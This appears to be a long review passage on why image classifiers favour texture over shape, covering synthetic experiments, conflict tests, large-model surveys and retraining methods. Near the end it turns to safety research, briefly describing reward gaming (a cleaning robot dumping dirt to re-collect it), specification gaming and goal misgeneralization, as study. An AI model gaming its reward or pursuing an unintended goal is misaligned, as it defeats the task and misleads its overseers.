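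Among 16 accurate networks trained with the same settings, the more accurate architectures had a higher shape bias because they gave more shape answers. Their share of texture answers had no clear relation to accuracy. So a better architecture seems to help a network use shape, even though the changes to the training images that most increased shape bias also lowered accuracy.

Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) changed the architecture of trained networks in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*. They modified max-pooling, a step that keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, by spreading out the positions it compares so that it covers a wider area. They then retrained only the final layer and kept the convolutional weights fixed. Accuracy improved on datasets in which shape matters most, such as sketches and illustrations. The researchers call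 texture bias inherent to convolutional networks, but their experiment shows only that pooling affects how well a network can use shape. It does not show whether the fixed weights came to favour texture because of the architecture or because of the training photographs.

### Striped squares and dotted circles

Unlike the letter experiment, Kayyam's own experiment lets networks choose between shape and texture. In the training pictures, every square has stripes and every circle has dots, so either feature is enough to get every label right. The pictures are 28 pixels wide, and the objects vary in size and position so that neither predicts the label. The experiment uses 5,000 pictures for training and 2,000 for testing.

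The experiment compared four networks on this task: a small CNN; a vision transformer; a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose units connect to every pixel instead of a small patch; and a sparse CNN, which keeps most of its units inactive. Kayyam trained each network ten times, with ten passes through the unaltered training pictures each time, and averaged the results. The tests used ordinary pictures, pictures with the textures swapped, pictures filled entirely with texture, and shapes with a neutral surface.

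All the networks were almost perfect when shape and texture matched. When Kayyam swapped the textures, accuracy at naming the shape fell sharply because the networks went by texture instead. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. The conflict test and the removal test therefore both showed a preference for texture, although their results differ greatly on ImageNet.

The advantage of this design over ImageNet is that both cues predict the label perfectly in training, so a network's preference for one must come from something other than how well each cue predicts the label. Kayyam thinks it comes from the architecture, because small filters respond to local patterns and pooling discards the exact positions that define a shape.

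The MLP also did better with texture than with shape, which is a problem for this explanation because an MLP has neither small filters nor pooling. Kayyam notes that any reliance on texture in an MLP must come from the data alone. If a network without convolution shows the same preference, convolution can't be necessary for it.

The more likely cause is that the textures are easier to detect than the shapes. A circle fills about 79% of the square that encloses it, so the two shapes differ only in the corners. For an object 12 pixels wide, the corners make up about 31 of 144 pixels, or eight per corner, and their positions change from picture to picture. Stripes and dots differ across the object's entire surface. This is a difference in availability, and networks also favoured the cue that covered more pixels in the earlier experiment with a coloured circle and a coloured square. With fainter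 textures, or with shapes as different as a star and a bar, the same networks might well rely on shape.

The test with texture alone biases the comparison further toward texture, because the texture fills the whole picture. Kayyam did this to avoid revealing any outline, but it gives the network more texture than the training images did.

The sparse CNN did noticeably better than the ordinary one on swapped textures and on shape alone, with no change to the data or the objective. This is Kayyam's best evidence that architecture matters. But the improvement disappeared on textured versions of MNIST and FashionMNIST, standard sets of small images of handwritten digits and clothes. Kayyam concludes that keeping units inactive doesn't by itself make a network represent global shape.

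### What each side has shown

Kayyam points out that people often confuse the question of whether CNNs are inherently biased with the question of which cue is more informative in natural images. Separating these questions resolves much of the apparent contradiction. A CNN may well tend towards texture when either cue is enough to classify the training images, as in Kayyam's pictures, and the photographs and crops used for ImageNet may strengthen that tendency. Hermann and colleagues found that changing the photographs can reverse the preference, but this doesn't rule out an inherent tendency towards texture.

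The sizes of these effects also don't show conclusively that training images influence shape bias more than architecture does. Changing the training images moved ResNet-50's shape bias by 43 points, while the four architectures in the cropping experiment differed by only 17 points when trained with random crops. But the researchers chose image changes that they expected to affect shape bias, and the four architectures are all CNNs. A wider choice of architectures might produce a wider range of scores.

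Researchers still disagree about whether better data can fix the problem. Kayyam argues that it changes a network's behaviour but not the underlying mechanism, so the bias returns when the pictures change. If this means that a standard CNN can't learn to prefer shape in a conflict test, the ResNet-50 that reached 62.2% is a counterexample. The claim is more plausible for how the parts of a whole object are arranged, since training on stylised pictures hardly helped with the visual anagrams. Even on that task, though, how transformers were trained made a large difference.

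Experiments on images 28 pixels wide can refute a general claim, such as that networks use shape whenever shape is fully predictive, but they can't show how strong the preference for texture is in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In ImageNet, neither cue is perfectly reliable and textures vary within a class, and the result also depends on cropping, network depth and the thousand labels. The sparse network's gains did not carry over even to digits of about the same size, which is a reason not to extrapolate from squares to photographs.

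Other artificial experiments have reached different conclusions. *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks* describes simulations in which researchers added an extra cue to small photographs, and concludes that plain CNNs lack the human preference for shape. Tartaglini and colleagues, however, cite a 2018 study by Feinman and Lake in which simple networks learned a shape bias from very few examples. These results probably depend on which cues the researchers chose and how easy they made each to detect.

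The letters would allow a better-balanced version of Kayyam's test. Researchers could train a network on large letters made of small copies of themselves, so that it could identify the letter correctly at either scale, and then test it on an H made of S's. The small letters would still have an advantage because they are repeated, but the network would have to distinguish the same 26 forms at either scale. Hermann and colleagues left the matching letters out of their experiment because they wanted to measure how well a network learns each cue separately.

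## Surveys of larger and newer models

Most of the networks in these training experiments were ResNet-50s or smaller. Engineers have since trained much larger networks on thousands of times as many pictures. If the preference for texture comes from ImageNet and the way people crop its images, the preference should be weaker in networks trained on other data.

### The rise in shape bias

In an early survey, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Robert Geirhos and others tested 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and the conflict pictures. Ninety people labelled the same kinds of pictures in 85,120 trials. The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the sets. Several also had a higher shape bias than standard CNNs, but none matched people's.

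The scores rose quickly after that. In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google described ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, compared with about 25 million in a ResNet-50. They trained it on about four billion labelled pictures, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. The same year, Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Geirhos tested three image generators in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*.

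| | Trained on | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 22% |
| ViT-22B | About four billion labelled pictures | 87% |
| Parti | Pictures with captions | 92% |
| Stable Diffusion | Pictures with captions | 93% |
| Imagen | Pictures with captions | 99% |
| People | | 96% |

An image generator normally turns a caption into a picture, so Jaini and colleagues had to run it the other way round. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models that use the caption to guide the removal of noise. To classify a picture $x$, the researchers add noise to it and ask the generator to restore it once for each category, with a caption such as "a bad photo of a cat". They choose the category whose caption gives the best restoration:

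$$\hat{k} = \arg\min_k\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\left[\,w_t\,\|x - \hat{x}(x_t, c_k)\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture with random noise $\varepsilon$ of strength $t$ added, $c_k$ is the caption for category $k$, $\hat{x}$ is the restored picture and $w_t$ is a weight for each noise level. If restoring a picture of a cat with elephant skin gives an average error of 0.20 under the cat caption and 0.23 under the elephant caption, the answer is "cat". Parti builds pictures piece by piece instead of removing noise, so for Parti the researchers chose the caption that made the picture most probable.

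Noise destroys fine surface detail before it destroys a large outline, so a diffusion model often has to rely on outlines during training. Jaini and colleagues tested this explanation by training a ResNet-50 to classify pictures with the same kind of noise added. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, so a high shape bias evidently doesn't require a generative model or billions of weights. Hermann and colleagues had found a smaller effect of noise in 2019.

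Imagen scored higher than people. People's score is probably inflated because they had trouble recognizing the textures. Imagen's may be inflated too, because the part of the model that did the classifying works on images only 64 pixels wide, which preserve little fine texture. Stable Diffusion and Parti use larger images and still scored above 90%, so low resolution can't fully explain the high scores.

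The choice of test still matters for large networks. Kim and colleagues compared three versions of OpenCLIP (an open counterpart of CLIP), trained on two billion captioned pictures, with three versions of DINOv2, trained on 142 million unlabelled pictures. They froze each network and trained a linear classifier on top of it with ImageNet's labels. On the conflict pictures, only one of the three OpenCLIP networks departed significantly from an even split between shape and texture. On REFINED-BIAS, their benchmark of separate shape and texture pictures, all three OpenCLIP networks favoured shape. The DINOv2 networks favoured shape on both tests.

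Kim and colleagues treat the OpenCLIP result as a failure of the conflict test because earlier work found that training on captions encourages the use of shape. That is a weak reason to prefer one benchmark, since much of the earlier evidence came from tests that also had problems. An even split on their benchmark has no fixed meaning either, but an ordinary ResNet-50 scores almost exactly even on the same classes, so OpenCLIP seems relatively better at shape than a ResNet-50.

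In both families, the more accurate versions were better at recognising both shape and texture. Three versions of each family is a very small sample, but the pattern suggests that a larger network can improve at shape without getting worse at texture.

### Failing on the same pictures

Two observers can have the same accuracy, or the same shape bias, and still disagree about most of the difficult pictures. In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed *error consistency*, a measure of whether two observers fail on the same pictures more often than chance would predict.

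Suppose two observers get shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the pictures right. If their errors are independent, the share on which both are right or both are wrong should be

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share on which this actually happens, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The measure $\kappa$ is 1 if two observers fail on exactly the same pictures and 0 if their failures overlap only as much as chance predicts. Two observers who are each 90% accurate should agree by chance on $0.81 + 0.01 = 82\%$ of the pictures. If they agree on 85%, $\kappa$ is only $0.03/0.18$, or about 0.17.

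The same arithmetic shows how a network can match people's shape bias and still behave differently. Suppose a person and a network each see 100 conflict pictures and go by shape for 90 and by texture for ten, which gives both a shape bias of 90%. If they go by texture on the same ten pictures, $\kappa$ is 1. If they go by texture on ten different pictures each, they agree on only 80, and $\kappa$ is $-0.02/0.18$, or about $-0.11$. The second case could arise if the network follows texture when the pattern is coarse and the person does so when the outline is hard to see.

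In the 2020 study, different CNNs made errors on much the same pictures, but the overlap between their errors and people's was only a little above chance. CORNet-S, the network designed to resemble the primate visual system, made much the same errors as a ResNet-50. The 2021 survey found that networks' errors still differed from people's even where their accuracy matched. Networks trained in different ways, with and without labels, tended to fail on the same pictures. Training on ten to a thousand times as much data often brought a network's errors closer to people's. The image generators had the closest match to human errors reported at the time.

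Some of this improvement could come from accuracy alone. If a person gets 95% of the pictures right and a network 70%, they must disagree on at least 25% of them. Chance agreement is 68%, so $\kappa$ can't exceed $0.07/0.32$, or about 0.22, however similar the two are. If the network improves to 90%, the ceiling rises to about 0.64. A fair comparison therefore needs networks of similar accuracy. $\kappa$ also doesn't depend on which wrong answer an observer gives, so if a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls it a bicycle, that counts as agreement.

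### Asking a model to use shape

Vision-language models pass the output of an image network to a language model, so a user can ask about a picture in words. In the 2025 conference paper *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Paul Gavrikov and colleagues tested such models on the conflict pictures. Some of the models' preference came from the image network inside them, but they often went by shape more than that network did on its own. None went by shape nearly as often as humans, who did so 96% of the time.

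The researchers then changed the prompt to encourage either texture or shape. Shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, with no change to the weights. Steering a model towards texture often worked better than steering it towards shape.

The language model can only use information that the image network passes to it. If asking for texture produces more correct texture answers, the texture information must have been available even when the model answered by shape. For these models, shape bias therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, unlike for a ResNet-50, whose only input is the image.

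The limited success with shape is harder to interpret. The image network may not pass on enough about the outline, or the language model may not connect the word "shape" with the right part of what it receives. Gavrikov and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, so their percentages don't describe the models now in use.

More recent work has tested multimodal models on a broader range of visual skills. According to the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), Gene Tangtartharakul, Storrs and other researchers gave AI systems tests that a neurologist might use with a stroke patient. The systems recognised a banana from its outline and a bear from its silhouette, but had difficulty with other tasks. Storrs mentions robotics as a field where detailed spatial understanding matters as well as naming objects.

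In 2018 VGG-19 got none of 40 outline drawings right on its first guess, so this is a considerable change, though a banana and a bear are easy examples. The test also means something different for newer models. Black silhouettes are unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet photographs, but training pictures from the web probably include many logos, road signs and children's drawings. A model trained on them may have learned to recognise both silhouettes and photographs without changing how it uses shape and fur to recognise a cat in a photograph.

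### More than 200 networks on silhouettes and fur

A September 2026 study in *iScience* by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested shape and texture separately. It compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods, using altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. The Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz describes the study in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026).

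Some of the altered pictures were solid black silhouettes. Others showed an isolated pattern, such as fur, with no recognisable contour. A third kind filled the frame with many small objects, which kept the details inside each object but destroyed the usual outline. These crowds resemble the pictures of packed bottles and clocks that Geirhos and colleagues used as textures. Kato and colleagues tested crowds and plain fur separately, so they did not have to count both as the same cue.

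No network fully reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions. When only the overall silhouette could identify the object, the networks consistently did worse than people. One of the wrong answers for cats was "crossword puzzle", according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). "Crossword puzzle" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and crosswords are made of flat black and white areas. If the cat was a silhouette, the mistake resembles VGG-19's tendency to label outline drawings "envelope".

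The silhouette result is more informative than the result for the whole human pattern, because a network can fail to match the whole pattern by outperforming people. For example, a network that recognised silhouettes perfectly would still fail if it named fur better than people do. Südostschweiz attributes the silhouette result to a basic difference between the brain, which gives priority to the whole form, and networks, which rely on local detail and texture. That fits the anagram scores of most networks, but unfamiliar pictures could also explain part of the gap, especially in networks trained only on photographs.

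The recent paper *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* uses computer models of objects to control the shading and shadows that reveal their depth. When the researchers left only an object's external contour and gave it a conflicting texture, five of the best networks named the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. People named the shape in 87% of trials when told to go by shape, and the texture in 56% when told to go by texture.

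The networks therefore had a shape bias of about 56%, well above that of a standard ResNet-50 on the original conflict pictures. The same formula would give people $87/(87 + 56)$, or about 61%, which is hardly different. This isn't a proper shape bias, because people had separate instructions for each cue, but it shows that a ratio can be a poor measure of ability. The study argues that the difference in instructions can't explain why people were better at shape. Even if every texture answer the networks gave had been a correct shape answer, their shape accuracy would have been only about 61%, compared with 87% for people.

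Networks also have trouble with broken outlines, although more training data seem to help. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) tested how well 50 people and 1,038 networks recognised objects from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels. People first saw highly fragmented black-and-white versions. They did well even when little of the contour was left, while most networks were barely better than chance. Only networks trained on about five billion pictures began to approach human accuracy. The group had published results from this line of work in 2025, in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*.

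People also did better when the fragments were short lines that followed the contour than when they were marks without a direction, which suggests that they were joining the fragments into an outline. This advantage was larger in networks trained on more data. So scale improves more than the score on the conflict test, and it probably also brings networks closer to how people put an outline together.

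### Size, data and objective

None of these surveys can show what closed the gap in the models where it closed. ViT-22B has almost 900 times as many weights as a ResNet-50 and learned from about 3,000 times as many pictures. It is also a transformer, and its training pictures had a different set of labels. OpenCLIP also has a different training objective, which is to match pictures with captions. The noisy ResNet-50 reached a shape bias of 78% with none of these changes, so there is no reason to assume that size was the main cause in the other models.

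Captions could encourage a network to use shape because they describe objects and their relations, or they could merely be a cheap way to collect two billion labelled pictures. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train the same network on the same pictures twice, once with captions and once with class labels.

The confounding also limits how well the surveys can test Kayyam's position that purely feed-forward CNNs will stay biased towards texture whatever data they are trained on. ViT-22B and the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 networks that Kim and colleagues tested are transformers, so their scores would be compatible with that position even if they all matched people exactly. Evidence against it has to come from CNNs, such as the ResNet-50 trained with noise, but that network has only shown a change in the conflict test.

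Many of the networks that researchers can download use the same few designs or were trained on the same photographs, so a thousand of them provide much less independent evidence than a thousand people would. A correlation across such a collection depends on which networks happen to be in it.

Kim and colleagues compared shape bias on the conflict pictures with accuracy on ImageNet. The more accurate networks leaned more towards texture among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, but more towards shape among different architectures trained in the same way. On their own benchmark, the more accurate networks leaned more towards shape in both groups.

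They regard the reversal as a sign that the conflict test is unreliable. They may be partly right, but the two results are compatible. Hermann and colleagues had already found that random crops raise accuracy and lower shape bias, while better architectures raise both. In a survey made up mostly of ResNet-50s, the more accurate networks would therefore tend to rely more on texture, while in a survey made up mostly of different architectures they would tend to rely more on shape, even if every network were measured correctly.

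The two benchmarks also rank particular designs differently. Swin is a transformer in which patches exchange information within small windows that shift from layer to layer, and CMT combines convolution with information exchange across the whole picture. Both recognised shape better than a plain vision transformer on the separate shape pictures. On the conflict pictures, CMT chose shape over texture about as often as the plain transformer did, and Swin chose texture more often. A network can therefore get better at recognising shape and still classify by texture when the two conflict.

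## Retraining networks to use shape, and what it gains

The networks in these surveys differ in so many ways that nobody can trace a high shape bias to one cause. Retraining a single design on altered pictures gives a cleaner comparison. It also tests the hope that a network relying more on shape will cope better with unfamiliar pictures, as people do.

### Replacing textures with paintings

In the same paper that introduced the conflict test, Geirhos and colleagues tried retraining networks to use shape. They gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. Two photographs of cats would usually get the styles of different paintings, so texture no longer indicates the class, while the outlines mostly survive.

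The algorithm behind the conflict pictures adjusts pixels step by step, which would take far too long for 1.3 million photographs. The researchers used a faster method called AdaIN, partly so that the training pictures and the test pictures wouldn't come from the same algorithm. AdaIN runs a photograph through a trained network and changes the average and the spread of each filter's responses to match those for the painting:

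$$\hat{F}_i = \sigma_i^{p}\,\frac{F_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} + \mu_i^{p}$$

Here $F_i$ is the response of filter $i$, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of its responses to the photograph, and $\mu_i^p$ and $\sigma_i^p$ are those for the painting. Suppose a filter's responses to the photograph at two positions are 1 and 3, and its responses to the painting have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. The new responses are 6 and 14. Both are stronger, but the second is still higher, so the photograph's layout survives. Another network then turns the new responses back into a picture.

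To check that this removed local cues, Geirhos and colleagues retrained several networks on the stylised pictures. Some of these were BagNets, which only add up evidence from small patches. The table shows the networks' top-5 accuracy when they were trained and tested on the same kind of picture.

| | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 48.9% |
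| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 10.0% |

BagNet-9, whose patches are too small to hold much besides texture and colour, loses almost all its accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the new dataset forces a network to combine information over long distances. Their conclusion is convincing for patches of nine pixels but less so for patches of 33, since BagNet-33 still reaches 48.9% accuracy. Stylising seems to remove fur much more thoroughly than it removes beaks and wheels.

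### What the retrained networks gained

Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 in three ways. They tested the retrained networks on ordinary photographs and on object detection, which requires drawing a box around each object as well as naming it. They also report results on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet validation photographs damaged in 15 ways, including noise, blur, frost and compression.

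| Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Detection score | Error on damaged pictures (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Training on stylised pictures alone raised shape bias from 22% to 81%. The gains in the last row come from a different network. The network with a shape bias of 81% was much worse at classifying ordinary photographs, no better at detection, and slightly worse on damaged pictures overall.

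The network in the last row finished its training with 60 more passes through ordinary photographs. All three retrained networks also started from weights already trained on ImageNet, so this one had far more training than the ordinary network. Its gain of 0.6 points on ImageNet may come from the extra training, but that is less likely to explain its gain of 4.4 points in detection. Geirhos and colleagues had expected detection to improve because the boxes follow the outlines of objects. But if that were the reason, the network trained only on stylised pictures should have gained too, unless its weaker performance on ordinary photographs cancelled the benefit.

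In a separate test with distortions of increasing strength, the network trained only on stylised pictures did better than the ordinary one with noise, reduced contrast and almost everything else, although it had trained on none of these. The exception was blur, which the researchers suggest is because paintings contain a lot of fine, sharp detail and the network came to rely on sharp edges. On the benchmark, this network likewise had lower errors than the ordinary one on all three kinds of noise but a much higher error on defocus blur (88.8 against 74.7). Training on both stylised and ordinary pictures lowered the error for 13 of the 15 kinds of damage, including three of the four blurs.

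Geirhos and colleagues attribute the robustness to the use of shape, since noise, rain and snow disturb local textures but leave an object's outline fairly stable.

### Does a preference for shape cause robustness?

Stylising makes texture uninformative, but it also shows the network a much wider variety of pictures, and variety alone could make it more robust. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*. They trained several ResNet-18s on ordinary photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. Some of the networks also learned from edge maps, which are drawings of an object's contours made by an edge-detection program. Edge maps keep the shape and remove the texture without adding variety of style. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs.

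The table gives the number of shape and texture answers on 100 conflict pictures, the shape bias calculated from them, and the average accuracy on pictures with the 15 kinds of damage.

| Added training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
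| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps and stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Mummadi and colleagues found that a network trained on edge maps gave four times as many shape answers as one trained in the ordinary way. Its shape bias, by the usual ratio, was 75% rather than 22%, yet its accuracy on damaged pictures was almost three points lower. They also report that edge maps produce a stronger shape bias than stylised photographs but much less robustness. The claim about shape bias is true if one counts shape answers, but by the usual ratio the network trained on stylised photographs has the higher bias, because it gave almost no texture answers.

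They conclude that stylising improves robustness because it varies the appearance of pictures that still look fairly natural, and that the higher shape bias is mostly a by-product. In line with this, styles taken from other ImageNet photographs improved robustness nearly as much as styles from paintings.

Training on edge maps may well give a network a fragile way of using shape. Noise covers a picture with false edges, so a network that relies on thin lines might fail even if the overall outline is a reliable cue. If so, raising shape bias isn't enough to make a network robust.

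Mummadi and colleagues also took a network trained on ordinary photographs, froze its filters, and retrained only the settings that scale and shift each filter's response. Retraining on blurred pictures raised its accuracy on such pictures from 43% to 77%. Retraining on stylised photographs raised the number of conflict pictures it classified by shape from 63 to 130 out of 400. The network evidently already had filters that could support both abilities but gave them little weight. This agrees with the readouts that recovered shape from the hidden layers of networks that classified by texture. Some of the gains from retraining may therefore come from reweighting existing filters rather than learning new ones.

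In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) made a larger comparison, of 48 networks that shared the ResNet-50 architecture and differed only in how they were trained. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell steadily as shape bias rose. Leaving aside adversarially trained networks, a higher shape bias correlated moderately with better results on sketches, artistic renditions and stylised pictures, but not with better results on anything else. Among the adversarially trained networks, those with a shape bias of about 50% did best on such pictures and against adversarial attacks.

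*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports that networks with a higher shape bias usually cope better with changes of style but worse with noise. Stylised training is an exception because it improved performance on noise, so the effect seems to depend on how one raises the shape bias.

Correlations like these can't show what would happen if shape bias changed and nothing else did. They also rely on the conflict test, which is a poor measure of how well a network uses shape. Doshi and colleagues found that masking the background raises an ordinary network's score about as much as stylised training does. Scores on the test might therefore correlate weakly with robustness even if using shape mattered a great deal to robustness.

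Doshi and colleagues have some evidence for this. Across their 86 networks, robustness to noise correlated at 0.81 with the score on visual anagrams and at 0.62 with shape bias. The correlations for relying on the object rather than its background were 0.76 and 0.32. So networks that recognise whole arrangements may also be more robust, even though preferring shape when it conflicts with texture doesn't predict robustness well. But many of the best networks on the anagrams also learned from far more pictures than the others, which could have improved both their anagram scores and their robustness.

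### Imitating infant vision

Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast and almost colourless world, and their sight takes years to mature. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on pictures altered to match measurements of human visual acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision from birth to age 25. Early in training the pictures are blurred and nearly grey, and a filter removes every spatial frequency too weak for an infant to detect. These limits then relax gradually. In one version, each pass through the training set represents two months of life.

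ResNet-50s trained the ordinary way on ecoset, a set of 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories, had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. With settings chosen to protect accuracy, the new method raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A balanced version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost about four points of accuracy, and a version tuned for shape reached 90%.

The development of contrast sensitivity increased shape bias the most. Networks that went through only that development reached a shape bias of 73%, while those that went through only the change from blurred to sharp pictures reached 41%. Lu and colleagues explain that strong spatial frequencies mostly carry a picture's overall structure, and weak ones mostly carry texture. Shape bias was lower when they applied the same alterations in random order, so variety can't be the whole explanation.

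The researchers chose their settings from 48 combinations, partly by how much shape bias each produced, so the high shape-bias scores are less impressive than they look. The other tests are more informative. In one, the parts of a natural scene form a hidden shape, and a network can name either the shape or the scene. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.7% of pictures, one trained on stylised pictures in 14.3%, and the infant-vision network tuned for shape in 36.2%. This is a real gain on a task quite unlike the conflict test, but the network still missed most of the shapes, which Lu and colleagues say people recognise effortlessly.

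The balanced version was also about twice as accurate as an ordinary network on pictures with severe noise, blur or bad weather. The blur result is the least surprising, because the network had trained on blurred pictures.

### Line drawings and event cameras

Li, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Learning More by Seeing Less*, trained a ResNet-18 on line drawings before showing it any photographs. A program made the drawings from the training photographs of STL-10, a small dataset with ten classes. Starting with drawings raised accuracy on photographs from 68.8% to 73.6%. Starting with pictures in the style of Matisse, Mondrian or Picasso helped less, so the extra stage of training doesn't explain the whole benefit. On ImageNet, with a different network, the gain was only about one percentage point.

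But the network didn't keep much of what it had learned about lines. A network trained only on the drawings recognised 62.6% of new ones. After further training on photographs, it recognised 29.5%, and guessing would give 10%. Texture and colour still help a network classify photographs, even if it has first been trained on drawings. The same concern applies to the network of Geirhos and colleagues that finished its training on ordinary photographs, because higher accuracy after such training doesn't show that the network is using outlines.

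In *The Shape of Events*, the information about edges comes from a different kind of camera. An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so it picks up contours more reliably than surfaces. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, took a ResNet-34 that had learned ImageNet from such recordings and used it as a teacher. The student, another ResNet-34, saw the ordinary photographs and had to match both the labels and the teacher's probabilities. Its loss was

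$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{label}} + \alpha T^2 L_{\text{teacher}}$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $T = 3$, where $T$ controls how far the training evens out the two networks' probabilities before comparing them. The teacher's term therefore had a weight of 1.8 and the labels a weight of 0.8.

The student's shape bias was 37.5%, compared with 21.2% for ordinary training, but its accuracy on ImageNet was 69.7% instead of 73.9%. Kihara and colleagues describe this as approaching human behaviour, which overstates the result, because the network still goes by texture more often than by shape. They also note that a change in preference doesn't prove that the network relies less on texture. A student whose teacher had learned from edge maps reached a shape bias of only 27.0%, so the recordings seem to provide something that edge maps don't.

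They also tested how useful each network's features are for other tasks, by freezing the network and training a new final layer on each of 19 datasets. On average, the student with the event-camera teacher did 1.6 points better than the ordinary network. A network trained on both ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet did 0.9 points worse than the ordinary network on average, and worse on 12 of the 19 datasets, although it beat the student on sketches. Kihara and colleagues suspect that the conflict test favours stylised training because both use style transfer. Geirhos and colleagues deliberately used a different algorithm for each, but the resulting pictures are still more like each other than like photographs.

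### Shortcuts that stylising leaves in place

A network that recognises animals by their fur gets a high loss on stylised pictures, because stylising removes the fur. But other shortcuts can still work. In ImageNet's photographs of tench, for example, the anglers' fingers mostly keep their outline when stylised, so a network can still use them to recognise the fish. If a network relied mostly on fur before, removing it causes errors, which training may reduce by using whichever remaining cue is easiest to extract.

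The test with hidden shapes suggests that this happens with scenes. Lu and colleagues found that the internal descriptions of a ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures mostly grouped the test's pictures by scene rather than by hidden shape. The network had a high shape bias, but that measure didn't detect the grouping by scene because the conflict pictures don't vary the scene.

Engineers could also randomise backgrounds, and then whatever shortcut they discover next. Each time, someone has to think of the shortcut and find a way to break its link with the label. A shortcut that nobody has thought of stays in the training pictures, and probably in the test pictures too.

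### Where texture is the right cue

A network that used only shape wouldn't follow the intended rule either. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, point out that shape alone isn't enough to tell a zebra from a horse. They trained ResNet-50s on 64 classes of animals and 64 of man-made objects, using either edge drawings and similar maps of shape, or pictures cut into pieces and shuffled to represent texture. Accuracy on animals was 68% with the shape maps and 75% with the shuffled pieces, while accuracy on man-made objects was 72% and 64%. The largest pieces were a quarter of the picture's width and could contain a whole ear or eye, so the texture results also reflect some local shape.

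The best cue also depends on how the picture has been damaged. Qiu and colleagues trained one network partly on the maps of shape and another partly on the shuffled pieces, and tested both on the usual 15 kinds of damage. The network trained for shape was more accurate on average, at 45.6% against 41.3%. But the network trained on shuffled pieces did better on all four kinds of blur and on an elastic distortion that bends outlines. With zoom blur, for instance, it got 50.8% right, against 44.2% for the network trained for shape.

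One proposed remedy is a network that extracts shape and texture separately and adjusts how much weight each gets for each picture. This is closer to the intended rule, which also relies on the coat in some pictures and the outline in others. However, the network also learns these weights from its training pictures, so they may be wrong for other kinds of picture.

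## Whether the texture case carries over to systems that pursue goals

Safety researchers cite image classifiers as simple examples of a failure they fear in more capable systems. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention a classifier that learned to identify which hospital had taken a chest X-ray instead of detecting signs of pneumonia, alongside a game-playing program that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. The comparison is useful only if following the wrong cue resembles pursuing the wrong goal closely enough that experiments on one provide evidence about the other.

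### Wrong objectives and wrong generalisation

A system can end up with the wrong goal because its designers rewarded the wrong thing. If they reward a cleaning robot for the amount of dirt it picks up, it may learn to empty its bin on the floor and start again. Researchers call this specification gaming. But a system can also learn the wrong goal when all its rewards are correct, if those rewards fit more than one goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give that name to cases in which the system then competently pursues the unintended goal in new situations. (Their first author is Rohin Shah, not the Shah of the simplicity-bias experiments.)

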